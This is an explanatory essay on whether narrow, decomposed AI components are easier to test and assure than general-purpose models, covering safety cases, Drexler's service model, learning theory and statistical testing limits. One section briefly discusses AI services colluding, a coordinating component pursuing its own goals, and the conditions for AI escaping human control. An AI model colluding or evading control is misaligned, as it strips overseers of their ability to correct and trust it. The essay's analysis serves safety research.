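# Are narrow, decomposed AI components easier to test and assure than general-purpose models?

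## What does it mean to narrow or split up an AI system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, sometimes with machinery attached, in which one or more models do part of the work. A model learns its behaviour from data, so nobody has written down the rule that turns an input into an output. This is awkward for engineers in aviation, road transport and medicine, who must show that a product is safe enough before it enters service, and usually do so by explaining how it works. Many therefore give each model a small job. A model that only finds the runway in a camera image can have a written specification, tests designed for that job and an alarm for outputs that make no sense. It is much less clear what a specification for a chatbot would contain.

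Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, make one version of the case for this habit. They place systems on a range from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". When a system has a specific purpose, they argue, engineers can list the harms it could cause, quantify them and work out how dependable the system has to be. Towards the other end, where products are built around a general language model, developers tend to try to make the model itself trustworthy, which Bloomfield and Rushby think typically gives little credible assurance. Their argument is mostly about the system's purpose, though, and a system with a single purpose can contain a model capable of many other things. So before asking whether narrow AI is easier to test, one has to know what has been narrowed, such as the system's purpose or the model's abilities.

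### Narrow training, restricted use and divided tasks

A *narrow model* is trained for a single task or a small family of tasks, while a *general-purpose model* is trained on broad data and can do many tasks that nobody specifically built it for. The difference is a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the whole range of human cognitive tasks. It places AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2 and the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. The car plans routes, avoids obstacles and follows traffic rules, but it still counts as fairly narrow because these tasks are all part of driving.

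An operator can also leave the model as it is and restrict its use, by limiting where and when the system runs, who may use it, which tools it can reach or which requests it will answer. *Scoping* means making a general-purpose model answer only requests that belong to its assigned job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish generality from efficacy, which is how much an agent can change in its surroundings, and point out that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools. A model that can only show text to a doctor is as general as the same model with a login to the pharmacy system, but the risks are very different.

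*Decomposition* means dividing a task among several components with defined interfaces. A *component* is a part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and job, which engineers can test separately. The opposite of a decomposed system is an *end-to-end model*, a single learned model that maps raw input to final action without separately specified stages. In a decomposed system, one component may contain a narrow model, another a general-purpose model, and a third only ordinary code.

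Any of these measures can exist without the other two. If an insurer uses a general-purpose model to sort incoming letters into six folders, and ordinary code discards any output that is not one of the six folder names, the model is very tightly restricted but neither narrow nor split up. A pedestrian detector fitted to vehicles in every country and climate is a narrow model in an unrestricted deployment. A research assistant that takes any question from anybody, and in which one copy of a general-purpose model plans, another searches and another writes, is decomposed but neither narrow nor restricted.

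Real products often combine purpose-specific and general-purpose models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in its template for safety arguments, which has separate modules for the system, for purpose-specific models and for general-purpose models. The template includes an optional link between the two kinds of model because purpose-specific models often build on general-purpose ones.

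### What "predictable" can mean

The usual reason for giving AI systems small jobs is that small systems fail predictably. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, defines predictability as the degree to which a system's state can be correctly forecast in quantitative terms. The definition doesn't specify what the forecast should cover, and a tester could want at least three different forecasts.

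One measure is the average error rate, which is how often the system goes wrong over many uses. It depends on both the model and the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. For example, a model that misreads children's notes will have a low error rate on an adult ward and a high one in paediatrics.

A system's average performance doesn't show which inputs will cause it to fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5 per cent. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, so a simple curve fitted to that feature predicts it quite well, and the same is true of B and fog. Predicting C and D requires both features. E and F would need something more complicated, if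 they have a pattern at all. An operator who knows this can keep A off winding roads and do much better than 62.5 per cent, but has no similar way to improve F's results.

According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), ordinary benchmark scores have limited power to predict success on individual tasks. The paper proposes rating the demands of each task and using those ratings to build a separate predictor.

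Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks from two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 general assistant tasks, and a checked set of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the model rated its confidence, and the researchers measured the calibration and discrimination of the ratings. Calibration is good if tasks rated at 80 per cent confidence succeed about 80 per cent of the time, and discrimination is good if successes get higher ratings than failures.

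A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination at all. If it succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time, its confidence matches its success rate but gives no clue about which tasks will fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

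The remaining forecast is about the worst thing the system could do. Accuracy doesn't measure this either, since it counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one error each. Rabanser and colleagues compute risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the expected severity when it does. They keep risk out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare disaster. The most recent models broke rules much less often than older ones, but high-severity violations, though rare, still occurred.

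Engineers can sometimes limit the worst outcome of an AI component's errors without being able to predict those errors. Habli and colleagues describe a drone whose flight stabiliser is an AI component. A check on the stabiliser's outputs keeps commands for unexpectedly large changes of direction from reaching the propellers. The check is a *runtime monitor*, a separate mechanism that checks a component during operation and can trigger a safe fallback. Nobody needs to know why the stabiliser produced a bad command for the monitor to work.

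Training a model for a narrow task does not by itself set such a bound. In another of Habli and colleagues' examples, a model learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The drugs included vasopressors, which raise blood pressure and can cause serious harm if the dose changes suddenly. The model recommended a large change between consecutive doses (more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute) in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients had made one in 3 per cent. After the researchers added a penalty for large changes, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, the figure fell to 8 per cent. But the penalty set no maximum size for a change, so a hospital that wanted one would have to add a check outside the model.

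### Terms from safety engineering

*Verification* means checking that a product meets its written requirements. *Validation* means checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* expresses the difference as two questions, "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Verification requires a specification, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* objects that general-purpose systems have none because they have no single task. This objection is strongest against the model on its own, since a hospital that gives the model one job can at least try to write requirements for that job.

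*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has the properties required of it. The current international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), ties assurance to a claim, a true-or-false statement about a well-defined property under stated conditions. "The software is safe" is too vague to count as a claim. An acceptable claim would be "On adult wards, in its first year, fewer than one order in ten thousand will exceed twice the correct dose." Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the evidence can become outdated. If somebody changes the prompt, the model or a tool, engineers have to retest whatever the change affects.

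A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. They concede that industries rely on safety cases because the method looks sensible, and that there is no conclusive evidence that it is useful.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions under which engineers designed a system or component to work, such as certain roads in daylight without snow. EASA uses the term for a single machine-learning component and calls the equivalent for the whole system its operational domain, while the car industry applies "ODD" to a whole vehicle or driving feature. EASA expects an ODD to list operating parameters with their ranges and distributions. Under safety guidance from the University of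 York, developers of self-driving vehicles should show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a human driver.

An *emergent failure* is a system failure that arises from interaction among parts, even though each part meets its own specification. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and services the machine incorrectly. No component appears to have failed when examined in isolation.

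### An invented example: the medication order

Suppose a hospital wants software that turns a doctor's notes about a patient into a medication order. The notes name the drug to start. Before writing the order, the software must work out the right dose and check that the drug does not clash with anything the patient already takes. Both designs below are invented for this example.

Design A is one general-purpose model that takes the notes and some instructions and returns the order. Design B is a chain of four components.

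| Component | Receives | Produces | What a tester must establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact extractor | The notes, as free text | A list: new drug, current drugs, allergies, weight, kidney function | Each item is in the notes and up to date, and the list omits nothing relevant |
| Interaction checker | New drug, current drugs, allergies | A clearance or a warning | It catches the dangerous combinations without so many false alarms that staff ignore it |
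| Dose calculator | New drug, weight, kidney function | A dose | The dose follows the hospital's rules for all permitted inputs, and the calculator rejects other inputs |
| Order writer | Patient's identity, drug, dose, clearance | The order | The order has the same patient, drug and dose that the component received, and no order appears without a clearance |

Design B specifies little beyond how the task is divided. The dose calculator could be a page of ordinary code. The extractor has to read free text, so it would probably be a language model. It might well be the same general-purpose model as in Design A, limited to extraction.

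For Design A, the tester compares the notes that go in with the orders that come out. The tester needs to measure how often orders are wrong across the hospital's real mix of notes, and to find which kinds of notes lead to errors (perhaps very long ones, or ones full of local abbreviations). The worst case depends partly on whether an order goes straight to the pharmacy or waits for a doctor's signature. The tester also has to show that the model only writes orders, since it can do many other things.

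Running the test set once is not enough to settle these points. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with randomness set to zero on the models that have that setting, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Many models were also sensitive to a rewording of the instructions. And when an order is wrong, the tester cannot tell from the order alone whether the model misread the patient's weight or got the arithmetic wrong. The tester can have the model write out its steps, but Pan and colleagues warn that these may not reflect how the model produced the answer, even when the answer is correct.

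For Design B, the tester has to establish each row of the table using the inputs that the component will get from its neighbours, not just clean examples. The tester also has to check that the components fit together. Engineers specify this in a *contract*, which states what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The dose calculator's contract might assume a weight in kilograms, measured in the past week. Unless the extractor guarantees that, a calculator that works exactly as specified can turn an old weight into a wrong dose. The tester then has to test the whole chain, from notes to order. NASA's handbook accepts that engineers can verify some requirements only at the lowest component level, but still recommends a final round of tests on as much of the end-to-end configuration as practical.

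Validation is largely the same job for both designs. Habli and colleagues cite a study of intravenous infusions in intensive care, where the official procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription first. In an emergency, or when doctors are too busy, a doctor sometimes tells the nurse to go ahead and writes the prescription afterwards. In either design, software that required a completed order before anyone could release the drug might meet every written requirement and still delay urgent treatment. The tester has to observe the ward to find this problem.

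## Why should a narrower task be easier to predict?

The dose calculator would be the easiest to test of the four components in the hospital's Design B. People who argue for narrow AI usually expect small tasks in general to share its advantages: fewer kinds of input, a correct output that somebody can write down, fewer available actions, and faults that engineers can trace to a specific part.

But the dose calculator doesn't need a learned model. Engineers use learned models when they can't write the rule themselves, and those tasks often lack some of these properties, even when they are narrow.

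### Testing the premises on a pedestrian detector

A narrow task can still have widely varied inputs. A model that finds pedestrians in camera images has one kind of output, a set of boxes around people, but its inputs are whatever a car's camera can photograph, in any light, weather and city. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the more extreme example of machine translation. This is about as bounded as a task can be, but the text may be about anything, and Drexler expects translation systems to improve with knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. Engineers can reduce the variety of inputs by limiting a model to an operational design domain, such as motorways in daylight, but they can do this with a general-purpose model too.

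"Detect a pedestrian" is also an incomplete specification. Whoever labels the images has to decide whether to count a person pushing a bicycle, someone climbing out of a parked car, a reflection in a shop window, or a pair of feet visible under a van. A developer can settle such cases in a labelling guide and add to it as new ones turn up. But nobody can write a guide that specifies which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, which is why developers train a model instead.

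Drexler doesn't see the lack of a formal specification as an obstacle. He points out that machine translation was developed without a formal specification of what it means to translate a language. The training data, objective functions and resource limits define the task implicitly, and the systems still only translate. This is a good answer to the worry that a model without a specification will do something other than its task, but it is less help to a tester, who has no written requirement to verify and so has to compare the model with labelled examples and make statistical claims about it. A narrow task is probably still easier to test this way than a broad one. People will mostly agree on where the pedestrians are in a street photograph, but they will agree much less on whether a business plan is good.

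The premise about actions is the most reliable of the four because engineers can enforce it. A detector that can return only bounding boxes cannot send an email. This limit comes from the interface rather than the training, so it would apply equally to a general-purpose model behind a filter that discards everything except boxes. A system with few possible actions can still cause serious harm. For example, a detector's report that the road is empty is one of its smallest outputs, but it can lead to a death if a child is crossing. With a short list of actions, engineers can at least work out in advance what the worst one would lead to.

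Tracing faults depends on decomposition more than on narrowness. If a car has separate components for detection, prediction and braking, engineers can check the logs after a collision to see whether the detector reported the pedestrian. An end-to-end model produces no such record. The check works only if somebody has specified what each component should have produced, so the problem of specification remains. It also finds no fault if every component met its specification.

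### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which developers could build many AI services, each delivering bounded results with bounded resources in a bounded time. This was an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with general abilities that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could come to cover any task although no single system did.

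Several of his arguments bear on testing. In CAIS, the process that learns is separate from the product that people use. Once developers have trained and frozen a translation service, for example, it does not change in use, so testers can examine the same version that customers will get. Developers can reuse a well-tested component, such as a vision system, in new products. They can also test a component on its own without worrying that it has some larger goal that gives it a reason to deceive them.

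He also argues that optimising a system hard for one task limits what else it can do, just as a race car can't carry a load of passengers. If developers also optimise for using less computing, the process will tend to remove any capacity for off-task planning, because that capacity is waste. Drexler concludes that abilities far from the task will be reliably absent even when nobody understands the model's internals. For example, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. Engineers can constrain a component further by controlling its inputs, because it can't pass on information it never had.

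The claim about absent abilities is now weaker, because a tester can no longer infer from a model's job that the model lacks other abilities. In a 2023 update to *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but that large language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He argues that general abilities make specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a general model to a role with further training and prompts. He describes the resulting focus on the task as "flawed, but bounded". Developers can still separate learning from use by freezing a language model before they deploy it.

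### The objection that generality pays

Richard Ngo (2019) raised a dilemma for Drexler's ideas in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. If each service is powerful, it is hard to make sure that each is safe, but if each is weak, it is hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't split cleanly. His example was the commentary he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations and essays, that kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He accepts that a capable system might turn out to be modular inside, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require humans to specify the modules' roles and interfaces, or even understand them, because end-to-end training was already outperforming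 human designs on fairly simple tasks. This complicates the testing argument, since nobody can test whether a module does its job without being able to state the job.

Ngo also expected many services to need the same underlying abilities, which would make it cheaper to merge them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, illustrates the saving with invented figures. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion from scratch and about $1 trillion with the shared model.

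The same essay gives a reason for specialisation to return at the end of the process. General models cost more to run, so after adapting one to a task, a developer will want to compress it as far as the task allows. But the compressed models still share a base model, and its faults may carry over to all of them, even if they do different jobs. For assurance, this raises the possibility of a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail at once for a shared reason.

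In his more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler maintains that events have supported his view in another respect, since systems with many AI components have become dominant. That is compatible with the objection, because such systems can be dominant even if their components are general-purpose models rather than narrow ones.

### Could a collection of services act as an agent?

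A system made of bounded services might not itself be bounded. Drexler argues that a set of services need not behave like a single agent with one goal. Services can compete and criticise each other's proposals, and a user can check one service's answers against another's. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, interact repeatedly and can observe each other's actions, so he recommends using many diverse systems without memory of past interactions. Diversity is harder to achieve when systems share a base model, but his 2023 update points out that developers can still vary models through training and prompting, and can leave out persistent memory.

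The 2019 report warns that coupled services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Ngo sees the danger in whichever component assigns the work. Combining bounded modules to perform new tasks takes broad knowledge and long-term planning, and if that component had goals of its own, it could use the modules to pursue them. Developers might divide that component too, but it is again unclear whether the divided version could compete with an undivided one.

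Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. They conclude that removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control scenarios. Training a model on limited data for a specific task restricts its intelligence. If that makes the risk of losing control small enough, they think people might be able to operate narrow agents safely, especially if engineers also restrict the agent's actions to its domain and have a separate, non-agentic AI check proposed actions for harm.

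However, Bengio and colleagues say that narrowness cannot eliminate the risks entirely and that narrow AIs could collude. They also warn that someone could turn even their own proposed non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. This method might also work with a set of narrow components.

Their discussion of narrow agents is brief and rests on argument, not experiment. It also addresses only loss of control, which is one kind of failure among several. A pedestrian detector is very unlikely to escape human control, but it may still miss pedestrians. The most precise argument that dividing a task reduces ordinary errors like this comes from learning theory.

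### When separate stages need exponentially fewer examples

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) compare a single network that maps sensor data to steering and acceleration with a system of separate modules for tasks such as detecting vehicles, finding lanes and choosing manoeuvres. Both worked at Mobileye, which builds modular driving systems. Their measure is *sample complexity*, the number of examples a learning method needs to reach, with high probability, a failure rate of at most ε.

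For the single network, they consider only checking the finished product. To distinguish a system that fails with probability ε from one that fails with probability 2ε, a tester has to see some failures. At a rate of 2ε, the first failure takes about 1/(2ε) examples to appear. If ε is one in a billion, that is 500 million examples, and they expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

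The modular system can do better because some failures require several things to go wrong together. Consider the module that keeps the car from hitting other vehicles. It fails when the detector misses a vehicle (event z₁) and that vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead (event z₂):

P(failure) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ given z₂)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than a vehicle in general. Dangerous vehicles are closer and therefore easier to see, and unusual types of vehicle are more often at the side of the road than immediately in front. Under this assumption, the failure probability is at most P(z₁) × P(z₂). If each of these probabilities is one in a thousand, the module fails at most once in a million times, but the tester only has to measure probabilities of one in a thousand.

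More generally, suppose that a module fails only if T events all happen, and that the earlier events make each later one at most c times as likely as usual. The failure probability is then at most cᵀ times the product of the separate probabilities. In the paper's example, three events each have a probability of about one in a million and c is 1.1, so the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Tens of millions of examples are enough to establish each one-in-a-million figure with reasonable confidence, while confirming the final figure directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸. End-to-end training needs exponentially more examples in the sense that each further event of this kind multiplies the number needed for direct confirmation by almost a million, but hardly changes the number needed to check the events separately.

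The saving in testing depends on the failures being nearly independent. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same vehicle one time in a million. If half of the camera's misses happen in heavy spray that also makes the radar miss the vehicle, both miss it one time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. A tester using random driving data has to look for joint misses to tell which case is true. If joint misses are as rare as hoped, this takes about as many examples as testing the whole module. Engineers can argue for independence from the physics of the sensors, but then the very low estimated failure rate depends more on that argument than on the data.

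The step from modules to the complete system also assumes that the system will rarely fail when every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that, if all the modules work at least half the time, the system's failure probability is at most twice the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, plus the probability that the system fails although every module worked. They take this last term to be close to zero and give the example of a tyre that suddenly bursts. But the term also covers emergent failures, which the proof does not limit and which a sceptic about decomposition would consider the main worry.

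### Supervising the intermediate steps

Later theorems isolate one part of the modular approach, training on correct intermediate results as well as final ones. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models a system that applies the same rule T times. Each application adds one symbol to the text so far, and the last symbol is the answer. A learning algorithm has to predict the answers for new inputs. With end-to-end supervision, its training examples contain only inputs and answers, while step supervision adds every intermediate symbol, or "chain of thought".

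The number of examples the algorithm needs depends on how rich the set of candidate rules is. The standard measure of this is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the rules can between them label in every possible way. Joshi and colleagues proved that with answers alone, the number of examples grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, T, and that for some sets of rules no method can avoid this growth. With step supervision, it grows at most with the logarithm of T. The difference arises because a hidden sequence of T steps could have gone in up to 2ᵀ ways if each symbol is 0 or 1, whereas a recorded sequence gives the algorithm T known steps to match.

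Step supervision makes a bigger difference to computing time. One of their cases uses a very simple rule that adds up weighted bits and compares the total with a threshold. Learning this rule with step supervision reduces to linear programming, which computers do efficiently. But no algorithm can learn to predict the answers in polynomial time from answers alone, assuming that a certain class of circuits is hard to learn, as standard cryptographic assumptions imply. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) also treats learning from answers alone as harder, but notes the advantage that each example needs only one query for a label.

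Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, settled much of what this left open. They proved that for any set of rules with finite VC dimension, the number of examples needed under step supervision need not depend on T. With answers alone, the number can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and proportional. Depending on the rules, a hundred-step task might need about a hundred times as many examples as a one-step task, ten times as many, or no more. They also proved that no single number comparable to the VC dimension can both identify the sets of rules with slower-than-proportional growth and bound that growth. Engineers therefore have no general formula for how many examples step supervision will save.

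Step supervision can save only so many examples, however. According to *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026), learning from answers alone takes at most about 40T/ε times as many examples as step supervision needs to reach an error rate 24 times lower. The proof runs a step-supervised method on every possible way of filling in the missing steps, then uses fresh examples to choose among the resulting predictors. This would take too much computation to run in practice, but it shows that the answers contain enough information to learn from.

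Sometimes the intermediate steps are harder to learn than the final answer. Suppose office software assigns each letter to one of a thousand categories, then sends every letter to the same desk. Learning the categories takes a lot of training, even though predicting the desk takes none. Hanneke and colleagues give an extreme example, a set of rules for which predicting the answer after any even number of steps takes no training examples. The answer after any odd number of steps, including one, is impossible to learn, even when all the steps are supplied. This doesn't contradict their main result, because the set of rules has infinite VC dimension. Real systems are rarely this extreme, but a car can brake correctly for an obstacle without identifying it as a pedestrian or a cyclist. A developer who requires a component to make that distinction adds another problem to solve and test.

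These theorems fit engineered components only loosely. They mostly concern one rule applied repeatedly, while a pipeline like the hospital's has a different component at each stage. Joshi and colleagues note that when the rule may differ from step to step, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T, even with step supervision. More important for safety, the bounds for both kinds of supervision grow roughly as 1/ε as the permitted error rate ε falls. Labels for intermediate steps can keep the number of examples from growing with the number of steps, but making failures very rare still requires many examples. The exponential saving in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction came from near-independence, and the later results provide no substitute for that assumption.

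### Average error and rare dangerous inputs

All of these theorems bound an error rate averaged over one distribution of inputs, and a small average can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of input. Suppose a pedestrian detector has a guaranteed error rate of at most one image in 10,000, and wheelchair users appear in one image in 20,000. The detector could miss every wheelchair user and still meet the guarantee, because those misses would account for only half of the permitted errors. In general, if the overall error rate is at most ε and a kind of input has probability q, the guarantee limits the error rate on that kind to ε/q, which is no limit once q is as small as ε. If the same detector were used outside a rehabilitation clinic, where wheelchair users appeared in one image in 50, its error rate would be at least 2 per cent, or 200 times the guaranteed maximum.

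The assumption that dangerous vehicles are easy to detect also may not hold for rare inputs. A lorry lying on its side across the lane is close and directly ahead, but it looks unlike almost every vehicle in the training images. Cars in ordinary positions account for most of the average score, so a detector that always missed overturned lorries could still score very well.

A narrow task does help with this problem, though not because of the theorems. For a pedestrian detector, engineers can list the groups that matter, such as wheelchair users, small children and people in dark clothes at night. They can then collect images of each group and set a separate error limit for each. The list will be incomplete, but it is hard to see how anyone would start such a list for a model that answers any question from anyone.

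## How much can testing show, and does splitting a system help?

A separate error limit for wheelchair users or small children is useful only if a tester can show that the pedestrian detector meets it. The same short calculation gives the number of tests needed for a pedestrian detector, a chatbot or a flight computer.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of its inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the operational profile. The system passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. If p is 3/n, this probability is about exp(−3), or 5 per cent, and it is lower if p is higher. So a tester who has seen no failures can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the tester needs about 3,000 tests without a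 failure.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson trace this *rule of three* to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. In their example, a hospital puts 100 low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in beds without heart monitors, and none comes to harm. The true risk could still be as high as 3 per cent, but it is probably a good deal lower, because 3/n is a worst case.

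One failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developers then change the system to fix the fault, the count strictly speaking starts again, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

The rule also depends on how the tests are run. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that the test equipment has to reproduce the real environment, the operational profile has to be accurate, and the *test oracle* (whatever decides if an output is right) has to be correct. For the hospital's dose calculator, the oracle could be a second program. For the fact extractor, it is probably a person reading the notes. If that person misses half of the extractor's mistakes, the real limit is 6/n. The tests should also be independent, and a tester learns less from 100 notes by one doctor than from notes by 100 doctors. Salako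 and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a cautious limit.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 342 years.

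Two papers from 1993 examined ways around this and found none that was good enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered testing a program, fixing each bug found, and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. They used data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

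*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate at that point. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones take longest to find, and removing them improves the system least.

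Littlewood and Strigini also point out that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the odds are about even that it will run for another t hours. Predicting more than that requires other evidence. A good record with the same development method doesn't add much. If ten earlier projects all met their targets, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target.

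Regulators do certify airliners, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain how. Engineers examine the design and construction as well as testing the result. If this makes them 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. They can also start by aiming for just the first year of service, when few copies are flying. That might require confidence in 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing could provide, and each year's experience then supports the prediction for the next. However, Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand a machine-learned component well enough to have that initial confidence. Its developers have to rely much more on test results.

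In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that others had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had only shown how much testing each claim needs, and left readers to judge whether that much was practical. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulator and the oracle were accurate.

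Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that it meets even their airliner target would take only 16 days of testing. The hospital's medication software is somewhere in between. It handles one order at a time and has a much less extreme target, but a person may need several minutes to check each result.

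### Testing the medication chain whole or in parts

Suppose the hospital wants to show that fewer than one order in 1,000 is wrong. Either design needs about 3,000 runs from notes to order without a failure. The number of components makes no difference, because the rule of three uses only the system's inputs and outputs.

For Design B, the tester could instead test the four components separately and allow each a quarter of the permitted failures. Each component must then fail less than once in 4,000 runs, and showing this takes 12,000 tests per component, or 48,000 in all. By comparison, 3,000 full runs involve only 12,000 component runs, because each full run uses every component once. Testing the components separately therefore seems to take four times as much work.

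But this calculation is too pessimistic. A component that fails once in 4,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of passing 12,000 tests. For the chain to fail once in 1,000 runs, all four components would have to fail this often, and the chance that all four would pass their tests is about six in a million.

The tester can avoid the waste by pooling the evidence. Call the components' failure rates p₁ to p₄. If the chain fails only when a component fails, its failure rate is at most their sum, s. The chance that every component passes n tests is about

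exp(−np₁) × exp(−np₂) × exp(−np₃) × exp(−np₄) = exp(−ns)

This is the same as the chance that a single system with failure rate s passes n tests. So if each component passes all 3,000 of its tests, that shows the chain fails less than once in 1,000 runs. This holds even if the components tend to fail on the same orders, because overlapping failures can only bring the chain's failure rate below the sum.

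*Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives a small example of the difference pooling makes. A system works only if both of its components work. One component has passed all six of its tests, and the other has passed all eight. With separate limits for the two components, a tester can claim with 90 per cent confidence that the system works at least 41.7 per cent of the time. Pooling raises this to 68.1 per cent, the same figure that six clean tests of the whole system would give.

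The two extra tests of the second component add nothing in Li's example, and in longer chains it also adds nothing to test some components more than the least-tested one. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) gives a general formula for the upper limit on a system's chance of failure when its components have passed all their tests. For a chain, the limit is 3/n, where n is the number of tests of the least-tested component. If the hospital tests its dose calculator a million times and its extractor 300 times without a failure, it can claim only that the chain fails less than once in 100 runs.

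Splitting a chain does not by itself reduce the number of tests, because the tester still needs at least 3,000 runs of each component, and 3,000 runs of the full chain would provide them.

### Where the savings can come from

Components may be easier to test than a whole system. Bishop and Povyakalo note that testing a whole system can be impractical because its subsystems are not all available at the same time. Checking the results may also take less time. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to compare an order with the notes, checking 3,000 full runs takes 500 hours, while a program can check 3,000 doses in seconds. But somebody still has to read 3,000 sets of notes to check the extractor, and that reading probably takes up most of the ten minutes.

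The hospital might also reuse a component, such as an interaction checker that passed all 100,000 tests at another hospital, but the other hospital's patients may be different. Bishop and Povyakalo address this mismatch between the test profile and the operational profile in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. In the simplest case, if no kind of input is more than five times as common at the new hospital as it was in the tests, the failure rate can be at most five times as high.

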